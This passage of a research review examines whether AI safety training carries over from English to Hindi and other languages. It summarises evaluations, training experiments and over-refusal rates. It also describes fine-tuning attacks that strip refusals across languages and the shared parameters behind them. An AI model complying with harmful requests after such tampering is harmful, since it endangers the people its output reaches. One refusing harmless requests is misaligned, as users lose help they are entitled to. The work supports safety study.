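which is exactly the published figure. The model would then be giving harmful answers to about 15% of the harmful requests in Hindi and to under 4% in the other languages. The same average would result if it scored 94.67% in every language. Nothing in the published results suggests that Hindi was in fact worse, but the pooled figure cannot rule it out.

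The closer an average is to 100%, the less any one language's score can fall below it. On claude.ai, the lowest-scoring of the seven languages must have scored at least 96.7%, even if the model made no mistakes in the other six. The same calculation gives a minimum of 62.7% for the API, which is too low to be of much use.

Over-refusal on the API averaged 0%, so the rate was zero or close to it in every language. The extra caution that Opus 4.6 showed in Hindi had therefore disappeared from this test, at least without a system prompt. On claude.ai, over-refusal averaged 0.34%, so the rate in a single language could be as high as 2.4%.

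Anthropic attributes most of the API shortfall against Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. The institutes saw a similar pattern in their joint exercise, but Anthropic graded strictly and counted many such answers as failures. Anthropic breaks the shortfall down by subject and not by language, so it is unclear whether these answers were equally common in Hindi and English.

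### Ability in Hindi and in smaller languages

Poor comprehension is one possible cause of safety failures, and Anthropic publishes scores that help to judge how likely this cause is in its own models. The table, from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, gives each model's score on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, as a percentage of its score in English.

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
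|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Every model's Hindi score is close to its English score. In Yoruba, a West African language, Fable 5.2 (released by Anthropic in November 2026) also scores close to its English level, but Haiku 5.5, the weakest model in the table, scores well below its own. The languages rank in the same order for every model, apart from one tie, and the differences between them are smaller for stronger models.

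With a gap this small, poor comprehension is unlikely to explain any safety failures by the strongest models in Hindi. It remains a plausible explanation for any failures by Haiku 5.5 in Yoruba. However, a model that scores well on a knowledge test in a language may still fail to recognise harm in it.

The scores also may not fully reflect ordinary use, because Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting and many people will use lower ones. Anthropic also advises users to write in a language's native script for the best results, so the Hindi figures may not hold for people who type Hindi in Latin letters.

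Anthropic gives only an average for other Indian languages. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, the test of India-centred knowledge, across ten Indian languages and English. Before its extra training, NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model scored 53.1 in Hindi, its best Indian language. Frontier models evidently perform far better in these languages than the small open models used in most academic safety research, which is a good reason not to apply results from one group to the other.

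Anthropic's safety tests cover seven languages, of which Hindi is the only Indian one. They exclude Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, the three weakest languages in Anthropic's ability table. The safety results therefore cover languages to which transfer from English should be relatively easy, and do not show what happens in Telugu or Kannada, let alone Bodo.

### Differences in tone between languages

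A model can also be equally safe in two languages but respond differently to users in each. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed 309,815 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May 2026. The conversations covered three Claude models and the 20 most-used languages on claude.ai, and all required Claude to make a subjective judgement or weigh one thing against another.

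Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the values expressed in each answer, such as politeness or caution. It then looked for values that tended to occur together and summarised them on four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. It also adjusted for the topic, the type of task and the values users expressed.

Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi, with more polite phrasing, humour and affirmation. In English and Russian, Claude more often questioned assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, get feedback that feels very different.

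This could affect accuracy as well as tone. If Claude corrects details less often in Hindi, a user who starts with a false belief may be more likely to keep it. However, a warm answer can also contain a correction, and the study did not count false statements, so it cannot show whether this happens.

Another weakness of the method is that the four scales account for only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, so a user's language is a poor predictor of the tone of any particular answer. A Claude model also did the labelling, and it might read politeness differently in Hindi and in English. To check for this bias, Anthropic translated 800 conversations into eight languages, but could not fully rule it out. Anthropic's possible explanations for the language differences include uneven training data and differences in how people talk in each language. In the second case, Claude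 might be adapting sensibly, but the study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

### Commitments and missing tests

In February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. In these, they recognised a need to strengthen models' abilities in many languages and to develop tests for under-represented languages and cultures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Recognising a need is a much weaker commitment than naming the languages they will test.

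In an account of current practice published in July 2026, the Forum reports that safety training rarely happens outside English and covers only a few high-resource languages when it does. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages. Tests for the most serious risks (advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) are even more concentrated in English.

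For these risks, testers need to measure uplift as well as count refusals. Uplift is how much more a model helps someone than other resources would. It depends on what the person could already find in their own language, so the Forum wants testers to measure what a web search in that language would provide. If little technical material exists in a language, the same answer from a model could help speakers who can't read English more than it would help English speakers.

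The Forum also recommends against relying on a single aggregate score. It wants developers to report results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often graders disagreed, and to check LLM judges separately in each language. Anthropic's pooled figures from September 2026 do not meet these recommendations, although its February results partly did. The Forum also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model or from the filters around it. Anthropic's separate figures for the API and claude.ai partly do this, but they show only the effect of the system prompt.

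No developer can test thousands of languages in depth, so the Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for the most important languages and a minimum standard of safety for the smallest. It recommends testing for attacks in more languages than for ordinary use because an attacker can choose whichever language works best, which means that testing in a small language also protects people who do not speak it.

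The Forum thinks translation alone will not produce good tests, because it misses harms that have no English equivalent. Singapore's media regulator instead had more than 350 people from nine Asian countries write their own prompts to expose bias. Their prompts drew over 1,000 stereotypes from the models in regional languages. This is harder to organise for weapons and cyberattacks, because the writers need to be fluent in the language and expert in the subject, and the prompts can be dangerous to share.

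AILuminate, the safety benchmark that supplied 400 of the prompts for the institutes' joint exercise, covers English, French and Chinese. The Forum reports that the benchmark's makers plan to add Hindi and Tamil.

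## Experiments that train safety in English and test it elsewhere

Testing a finished model rarely reveals why it is less safe in one language than in another. Researchers can learn more by training a model on English safety examples alone and measuring its behaviour in several languages before and after. If the model becomes safer in Hindi, the English training caused the change, because the model received no other training in between.

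Any further training can slightly shift a model's answers, so a good experiment includes a second copy of the model trained on a comparison set, such as the same examples in another language.

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Their numbers are out of date, but developers still use the same kinds of training.

### What the training formula contains

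One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and needs no separate reward model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log (π_θ(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log (π_θ(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ) ]

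- x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one.
- θ stands for the parameters, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before training.
- β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
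- E is the average over all pairs in the training set.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The number inside σ then rises to 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

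The formula doesn't refer to any language. If every x and y is in English, no Hindi sentence affects the loss, so any change in the model's Hindi output must come through the parameters and internal representations that the two languages share.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that training models in English to avoid toxic text can also work very well in other languages. They used DPO with 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They tested the models in 17 languages, with about 1,000 prompts per language that tend to draw out toxic text. They generated 25 short continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged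 over the languages.

| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, improved less, probably because the team trained less than 2% of their parameters to save memory. BLOOM 1.7B also stayed more toxic when the team trained it this way than when they trained it fully.

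In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which, along with Arabic, had the fewest training tokens of the model's 17 languages. To test whether shared representations explain the pattern, Li and colleagues measured how often they could find the English version of a sentence from the model's internal representation of it in another language. The more often this worked for a language, the more toxicity fell in that language, with a correlation of 0.73 in mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models. They also traced part of the effect to neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages.

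The training made the continuations less predictable to a separate language model, a sign of less fluent text, and in the larger models it also made them less varied. Over-refusal does not arise here, because these models continue a text rather than answer requests. The results do not cover the smallest languages, because Perspective does not support them.

### Little change in refusals

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite for refusals. They trained Llama 2 7B on English conversations from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They tested it with harmful prompts in five languages with plenty of text (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five with little (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). Software translated the prompts from English and the answers back into English, and GPT-4 graded the answers.

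Their main measure, the harmful rate, fell from 86% to 43% in English after supervised fine-tuning on the English examples. In Urdu, the closest of these languages to Hindi, it went from 74% to 72%. The average for the five low-resource languages went from 80.4% to 79.6%. (The paper prints 81.6%, but its five figures average 79.6%.)

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, which made up about three-quarters of the untrained model's output in English. The next table therefore converts the published rates into shares of all prompts. It also includes Llama 2 Chat, which Meta itself trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

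| Language | Model | Refused | Harmful | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Untrained | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| English | English safety training | 26% | 19% | 55% |
| English | Llama 2 Chat | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Chinese | Untrained | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| Chinese | English safety training | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| Chinese | Llama 2 Chat | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| Urdu | Untrained | 6% | 18% | 76% |
| Urdu | English safety training | 6% | 17% | 77% |
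| Urdu | Llama 2 Chat | 16% | 22% | 62% |

Training in English taught the model to refuse in English, and these refusals mostly replaced irrelevant answers. Refusals rose slightly in Chinese, did not rise in Urdu, and fell from 12% to 9% in French. The failure to transfer was therefore not limited to low-resource languages.

Shen and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same examples in Kamba, a Kenyan language. This lowered the harmful rate in English only from 86% to 79%, so most of the improvement after English training came from learning the content of the examples, not from further training alone. But the Kamba training did not lower the rate in Kamba, which went from 74% to 75%. The model may have been too weak in Kamba to learn from the examples, or the machine translation may have been too poor.

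Llama 2 Chat refused far more often than the untrained model in all three languages. Meta did not disclose which languages it used for safety training, so this does not prove that the training carried over from English. It does suggest that the small experiment understates what thorough training can do. When a model gives irrelevant answers to most requests, it is hard to tell whether it has learned which ones to refuse.

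### Why the two results differ

The choice of languages explains only part of the conflict between the two studies. Li and colleagues tested no language as small as Kamba or Igbo, and Hindi was among the three languages in which mGPT improved least. But both studies tested Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. In Li and colleagues' study, toxicity fell sharply in the three European languages. In the other study, the harmful rate across all four languages fell only from about 75% to 71%, while the English rate fell by 43 points.

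Both teams trained Llama 2 7B and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the choice of model can't explain the difference in their results either. English training cut the model's toxicity from 55.5% to 21.4% across 17 languages in one study but barely changed its refusals outside English in the other.

That leaves the kind of harm and the details of the training. A model can write less toxic text just by making certain words and ideas less likely, and it may represent those similarly in many languages. Refusing a request takes several steps, from understanding it to declining, and each step can fail in Urdu even if it works in English.

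Li and colleagues also think that transfer depends on the task. They cite a study in which preference training on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages. In another study they cite, an English reward model worked for training models to summarize in other languages. Still, the two teams used different datasets, training methods and measures of harm. A cleaner test would train one model on both tasks by the same method and compare the results in the same languages.

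A newer experiment, reported in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), removes one of these complications. Researchers disabled refusal inside a model, then trained it to refuse again with examples in 12 European languages. Any refusals after that must come mainly from the new training, not the developer's earlier work. English-only training still transferred unevenly, according to the summary in Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), *How I Aligned Your Model*. Uneven transfer is therefore not limited to old models or languages with very little text.

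### Where the 49–50% figure comes from

Shen and colleagues also translated the safety examples and trained on all ten languages at once. This supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource group and from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource one. In Urdu the rate fell by 6 points, compared with 2 points from English examples alone, but at 68% it was still high. They tested only harmful prompts, so the experiment does not show whether over-refusal increased.

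Training with a reward model did worse. The low-resource average went from 80.4% to 78.0%, and in Urdu the harmful rate rose from 74% to 80%. To find out why, the team looked at the reward model itself. It had learned to score the better of two answers higher by minimising

L = −Σ log σ( R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋) )

where R(x, y) is the score that it gives to answer y. This has the same shape as the DPO loss, with scores in place of the probability ratios. The model picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. An extra training technique raised the figures to 65.9% and 49.9%.

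*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 207 studies, has since generalized from these two numbers. It reports that reward models reach only 49–50% accuracy in low-resource languages, and concludes that safety training after pretraining is "structurally ineffective" there, regardless of model size.

The 49–50% range comes from only two versions of one reward model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over five languages that do not include Hindi. The experiment did not vary the model's size, so it cannot show that size makes no difference. Even in English and the other large languages, this reward model was wrong about a third of the time. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that the figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs independent replication, but their opening summary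 does not mention this.

Some of their supporting evidence appears to come from the same experiment. They credit Dang and colleagues (2024) with finding that reward-based training across languages improves safety by only 2.4% in low-resource languages, the same size as the drop from 80.4% to 78.0% in Shen and colleagues' results. They also cite Shen and colleagues for how GPT-5 behaves in Javanese, although that paper tested GPT-4 and appeared before GPT-5 existed.

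Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 guard models on 50 dialects of English. The models recognised harmful text with 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% on average in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the overall gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, though the models still missed 5.6 to 6.4 points more of the harmful text in six dialects. The team interprets the remaining gap as support for the view that later training cannot make up for text missing from pretraining. But fine-tuning removed nearly all of the overall gap, so the result counts at least as much against that view.

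Shen and colleagues' own test of the pretraining explanation is also inconclusive. They repeated the multilingual fine-tuning with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on text in many languages. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than before in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change.

Ghosal and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for safe and unsafe answers overlapped in Bodo, which suggests that reward models can still fail in this way. The same model did separate safe from unsafe answers in Hindi, so the 49–50% figure is a warning about very small languages in 2024 and should not be applied to Hindi.

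### Training that links languages directly

The DPO loss has no term for other languages, so several teams have added one. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary safety training in one language and adds a consistency loss, which pushes the model's internal representations of the same content in different languages to point in the same direction. The method is easy to extend because it needs no model answers in the other languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it improves safety across languages in a single round of training.

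Consistency training targets a plausible cause of failed transfer. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's representation of harm in English, although that evidence is correlational. But consistency training might also copy mistakes from English. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless question in English, bringing the Hindi representation closer to the English one could make it refuse the Hindi version too.

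*MPO* (2025) describes a related method based on the reward gap, which is how strongly the model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. The method measures this gap in the language the model handles best, then trains the model to bring the gap in each of the other languages closer to it. The researchers report that this made Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 safer than existing methods did. They justify the transfer by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, which is more convincing for bomb-making than for caste insults.

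Both teams report little or no loss of general ability. That is reassuring about the models' usefulness, but it doesn't show whether they over-refuse. A model can keep its score on exam questions and still start refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Another approach is to adjust a different part of the model for each language. Banerjee and colleagues' method finds the components most responsible for harmful answers in a language and changes only those, about 3% of the parameters. It improved safety in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while largely preserving scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness. They give no figure for over-refusal. Safety does not transfer automatically with this method, because someone has to identify the right components in every language.

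Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers have to choose a language for the reasoning in the training examples. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili (2026) found that translating this reasoning worked better than English-only safety training, often even on English tests. This was a small five-week project, so the result needs confirmation.

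Training a model on a stronger model's refusals can also make it less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe training open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which raised the success rate of some attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous refusals in the training data, and removing those reduced the loss of safety.

### Matched harmless examples

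Neuwinger and colleagues address over-refusal through the training data. They start from a harmful English prompt and replace the words that make it harmful with labelled blanks. This leaves a harmless template, which a language model will translate without refusing. They then fill the blanks in each language with harmful terms, harmful terms specific to the local culture, or harmless terms. A model trained on the results sees harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording, so it cannot succeed by refusing everything phrased in a certain way.

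Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on data developed from 2,000 English prompts and their variants in 44 languages made models more resistant to attacks and also reduced over-refusal outside English. This is the only remedy here reported to improve both.

They also tested current open models on 500 prompts held back from training. The table shows each model's compliance rate on the original English prompts and its average rate across their translated variants. The last column shows the share of matched harmless prompts that each model refused.

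| Model | Complied: English | Complied: translated | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.8% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2.8% | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 4.3% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.7% | 2.8% | 29.6% |

The safety gap between English and other languages has almost disappeared for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, but both refuse many harmless prompts. OLMo refuses the fewest harmless prompts and has the largest gap. The two versions of Apertus, an open Swiss model, differ in the same way. The newer one complies with far fewer translated harmful requests but refuses more than twice as many harmless ones. Much else may have changed between the versions, so this is not a controlled experiment.

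The reported over-refusal rates are probably overestimates. When fluent speakers checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some refusals counted as wrong may have been reasonable. The figures are also averages over dozens of languages and do not show how the models did in Hindi.

Careful selection of training data may matter more than quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues report that in Paul and colleagues' work on Hindi, 40,000 filtered examples did as well as or better than 200,000 unfiltered ones. This is encouraging for smaller languages, if translation into them is good enough to produce 40,000 filtered examples.

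### Training a guard model in Hindi

Safety training can also carry over from languages other than English. Bansal and Mishra trained separate versions of CREST, the guard model for 100 languages, on Hindi, Kannada or Sindhi alone and tested each on 15 Indian and neighbouring languages. They report average F1 scores of 85.6% for the version trained on Hindi, 84.8% for the Kannada one and 78.0% for the Sindhi one. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

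Hindi's lead over Kannada is less than a point and may mean little. Sindhi is clearly worse as a source because much of what the model learned from it did not carry over to the other languages. The Sindhi version did learn to recognise harm in Sindhi, scoring 85.6% on Sindhi prompts, almost the same as the Hindi version's 86.1%. On Assamese prompts, the Assamese version scored only 0.7 points higher than the Hindi version. A team with no labelled data in a small Indian language could therefore lose little by using Hindi examples.

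Training on a language related to the test languages also helped. On six Indian languages, a version trained on Hindi scored 86.3%, one trained on Chinese scored 82.7%, and one trained on both scored 87.6%.

These averages hide a problem with false alarms, the guard model's form of over-refusal. Four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so a model that flagged every prompt would get a perfect F1 of 100% on them. Another test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. There, the same model would catch everything and be right half the time, for a score of

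2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 67%

The Hindi version scored 72.4% on that test, not much better. When Bansal and Mishra added Chinese data, scores rose on all four harmful-only tests and fell on both tests that include harmless prompts, probably because the combined version flagged more prompts of every kind. A chatbot that used it as a filter would then refuse more harmless questions in Hindi, even though the guard model's average score improved.

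## Experiments in which fine-tuning one language weakens safety in others

Fine-tuning a model in one language can weaken its safety in others because the languages share parameters. Companies and volunteers often fine-tune open models to add a skill or a language, and their training examples may include harmful material or contain no refusals. Researchers have studied both cases by training a model in one language and testing it in several.

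### Harmful examples in one language

Poppi, Yong and colleagues published the first clear result in October 2024, in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, using only one language for each copy, such as English, Hindi or Bengali. They then tested the copies with harmful prompts in nine languages. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic graders both labelled it harmful, so their rates may be slightly low.

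Compliance rose sharply in every language tested, whichever language the training examples were in. The table shows results for Qwen2 7B in five of the languages, before and after training on the English examples. The knowledge scores come from a translated version of the MMLU general-knowledge test.

| Language | Complied: before | Complied: after | Knowledge: before | Knowledge: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
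| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 50.5 | 42.0 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 54.2 | 51.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B did worse. After the same English training, its compliance rate rose from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali and from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic.

Poppi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmful examples removed the models' safety without hurting their ability in other languages. That holds for Llama in Hindi, where its knowledge score fell only from 42.9 to 41.8. It is less true of Qwen2 in Bengali, where the score fell by 8.5 points, and by about as much when the harmful examples were in Italian or Chinese.

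These results seem at odds with those of Shen and colleagues, who found that safety training in English barely changed refusals in other languages. One plausible explanation is that safety training has to get every step of a refusal working in a language such as Urdu, while harmful training only has to break one step that all languages share. Shen and colleagues also started from a model with no safety training, whereas Poppi and colleagues started from newer models that already refused reliably in many languages.

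### Parameters that several languages use

Poppi and colleagues' own explanation is that much of a model's safety depends on parameters that serve all its languages. To find them, they gave each parameter i an importance score:

Iᵢ = average over x of | (θᵢ_after − θᵢ_before) × ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ |

- θᵢ_before and θᵢ_after are the parameter's values before and after the harmful training.
- x is a harmful request with a compliant answer, from a set the model did not train on.
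- L(x) is the loss, which is lower when the model finds that answer more likely.
- ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ is the slope, or how fast the loss changes as the parameter changes.

A parameter scores highly if it changed and the change affects harmful answers. The score is the size of the change multiplied by the slope, so a change of 0.01 where the slope is 2 scores 0.02, and even a large change scores zero where the slope is zero. The team kept the top 20% of parameters, then repeated this with the requests in different languages to see whether the same parameters scored highest.

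The top fifths of parameters for different languages often overlapped. In the Qwen2 copy trained on English, the top fifth for English shared 90.5% of its parameters with the top fifth for Italian, 67.7% with that for Bengali and 61.5% with that for Arabic. Two random selections would share 20%. In the Llama copy trained on Hindi, the top fifth for Hindi shared 67% to 71% of its parameters with those for the other four languages.

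Some of this overlap comes from the method. Each parameter's movement is the same whichever language the requests are in, so parameters that moved a lot tend to score highly every time. Harmless requests show the size of this effect, because they also shared 36.2% of the top parameters in the English-trained Qwen2 and 50.8% in the Hindi-trained Llama. Shared subject matter could account for part of the remaining difference, because the harmful requests were translations of one another, while the harmless ones came from a different dataset.

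In a second, more convincing test, the team copied only the parameters that were important in all five languages from the English-trained Qwen2 into the original, safe model. These made up 45.8% of the most important fifth, or about 9% of all parameters. The compliance rate rose from 0% to 31.7% in English and from 9.0% to 29.8% in Bengali. Averaged over the five languages, copying these parameters reproduced about half of the damage.

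The shared parameters are enough to cause harm in many languages, but other parameters can cause it too. When the harmful training was repeated with the shared parameters frozen, it changed others instead. Copying this new set into the safe model did almost as much damage, with compliance at 30.5% in English and 30.8% in Bengali. A developer therefore can't protect a model just by freezing the parameters that matter most for safety.

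Overlap is also a poor predictor of how much safety weakens in each language. The Qwen2 copy trained on Chinese complied with harmful requests more often in English than in Chinese, even though Chinese necessarily has the greatest overlap with itself.

The newer *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) gives limited support to the idea of shared parameters. It reports that harmful prompts translated into languages such as Bengali, Korean and Thai activate the same neurons the researchers identified in English. The study covers only harms such as weapons, self-harm and extreme violence, so its results may not apply to caste insults.

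Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, found that languages share only part of a model's safety mechanism. They strengthened and weakened one layer at a time and measured the change in the number of safe answers to harmful prompts in 18 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 mattered in many of the languages, layers 12 to 14 mattered mainly in Japanese and Korean, and a few later layers stood out only in Dutch. If part of the mechanism is specific to particular languages, fine-tuning in one language should weaken safety more in some languages than in others, as it does when the training examples are harmless.

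### Harmless examples in nine languages

Most people who fine-tune a model do not want to make it harmful, so accidental damage to safety is probably a more common risk than deliberate damage. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied accidental damage in more languages than anyone before them in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used a language model to write 1,000 ordinary requests and answers in English and checked by hand that none touched on safety. They then machine-translated the set into Hindi, Chinese, Danish, Greek, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

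The team trained six small models, two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used each language separately, with three repeats and two lengths of training. With the untrained originals and 27 extra models for a check on the settings, that made

6 × 9 × 3 × 2 + 6 + 27 = 357 models

They tested each fine-tuned model on the same 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on. Native speakers corrected the translated prompts. Software translated the answers back into English for an automatic grader. Reviewers found 99% of sampled answer translations accurate for Hindi, but only 74% for Irish and Tagalog.

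In the best-known result, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese after training on the Portuguese examples as it had before. Training on the English examples barely changed its behaviour in English, and training in other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful English prompts. A developer who adapted this model to another language and tested it only in English could easily conclude that it had become safer.

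The "four times" figure partly reflects a low starting point, since the models usually complied less often in other languages than in English before any training. For example, the smaller Gemma model's compliance rate in Portuguese rose from 17.7% to 60.3% after Portuguese training, which is 3.4 times as high. Its English rate rose from 30.2% to 65.5% after English training, or 2.2 times as high. The two increases are much closer in percentage points, at 43 and 35. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that, in two-thirds of cases, training and testing in another language raised compliance by a larger ratio than doing both in English.

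For Hindi, the paper gives exact figures for the smallest model in each family. Each of these models was trained on the Hindi examples at two strengths.

| Model | English prompts: before | Milder training | Stronger training | Hindi prompts: before | Milder training | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
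| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

Hindi training made Gemma much less safe in both English and Hindi. It made the smaller Llama model less safe in English, with mixed results in Hindi. The larger Llama 3.2 3B complied more often in both languages after training on the Hindi examples.

Qwen3 0.6B complied with harmful prompts far less often after fine-tuning, but it also became less likely to carry out harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training had damaged the model generally rather than made it safer. When they trained on the examples five times instead of once, compliance often fell to zero, which they interpret as a collapse in ability. The model also had few refusals to lose, since it complied with 83.2% of the English prompts before fine-tuning.

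### Ability scores as a warning sign

Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in compliance and changes in scores on a short version of MMLU, so a model that still scores well on ordinary tests has not necessarily kept its safety. In Gemma 3 1B, compliance rose most in the versions whose scores improved. In Llama 3.2 1B, it rose while scores fell, and in the Qwen models and Gemma 3 4B, it mostly fell while scores held steady or improved.

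The short MMLU test is in English, so it could miss a loss of ability in Hindi. But the team also measured how well each model predicted text in the language it was trained on, and only Irish stood out. Irish also had the worst training data. Reviewers judged 17% of a sample of its translations inaccurate, compared with 1% for Hindi. An unnoticed loss of language ability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes in Hindi.

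Languages with more text were sometimes more fragile. In the two smallest Gemma and Llama models, fine-tuning in a language with more text raised compliance more when the models were tested in that same language. The correlations were 0.70 and 0.84, but each is based on only nine languages, and the larger models showed no significant relation.

### How much the training settings matter

Hawkins and colleagues used a stronger setting than many developers would. They trained a small set of added parameters and multiplied their effect on the model by 8. This raised the effective learning rate, which is roughly how much the model changes at each step, above the usual level for training a whole model. They argue that a model needs such a setting to adapt quickly to only 1,000 examples. To check whether the setting caused their results, they retrained the three smallest models with a factor of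 2.

Under the milder setting, most of the changes were smaller but did not disappear. The Hindi-trained Gemma complied with 44.8% of harmful prompts in English, compared with 76.8% under the stronger setting and 30.2% before fine-tuning. The paper says all the models changed significantly under the milder setting, but Llama 3.2 1B's compliance in English rose only from 34.5% to 35.0% after English training. Hindi training weakened that model's safety in English more.

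The check also shows that the training setting can reverse the result. Llama 3.2 1B complied with Hindi prompts slightly more often after milder Hindi training, which would suggest that the training made it a little less safe in Hindi. It complied much less often after stronger training, which would suggest that the training made it safer.

The team also gave three larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the milder training in English and Hindi. Llama 3.1 8B complied more often with English prompts, but this time English training did more damage than Hindi training. The two Qwen models again complied less often. Llama and Qwen's compliance in English mostly changed in the same direction as in the smaller models. The Gemma family was less consistent, since after training Gemma 3 1B usually complied more often with English prompts and Gemma 3 4B usually less.

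Cohere Labs' volunteer project *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful examples and tested it on prompts mixing Hindi or Romanian with English. Safety fell after as few as 50 examples in one setting but fell much less in another. About 45% of the answers from the versions trained in English were neither refusals nor harmful, because the model replied in the wrong language, translated the prompt or produced nonsense. The work is preliminary, but it is another reason to count such answers separately when a model's compliance rate falls.

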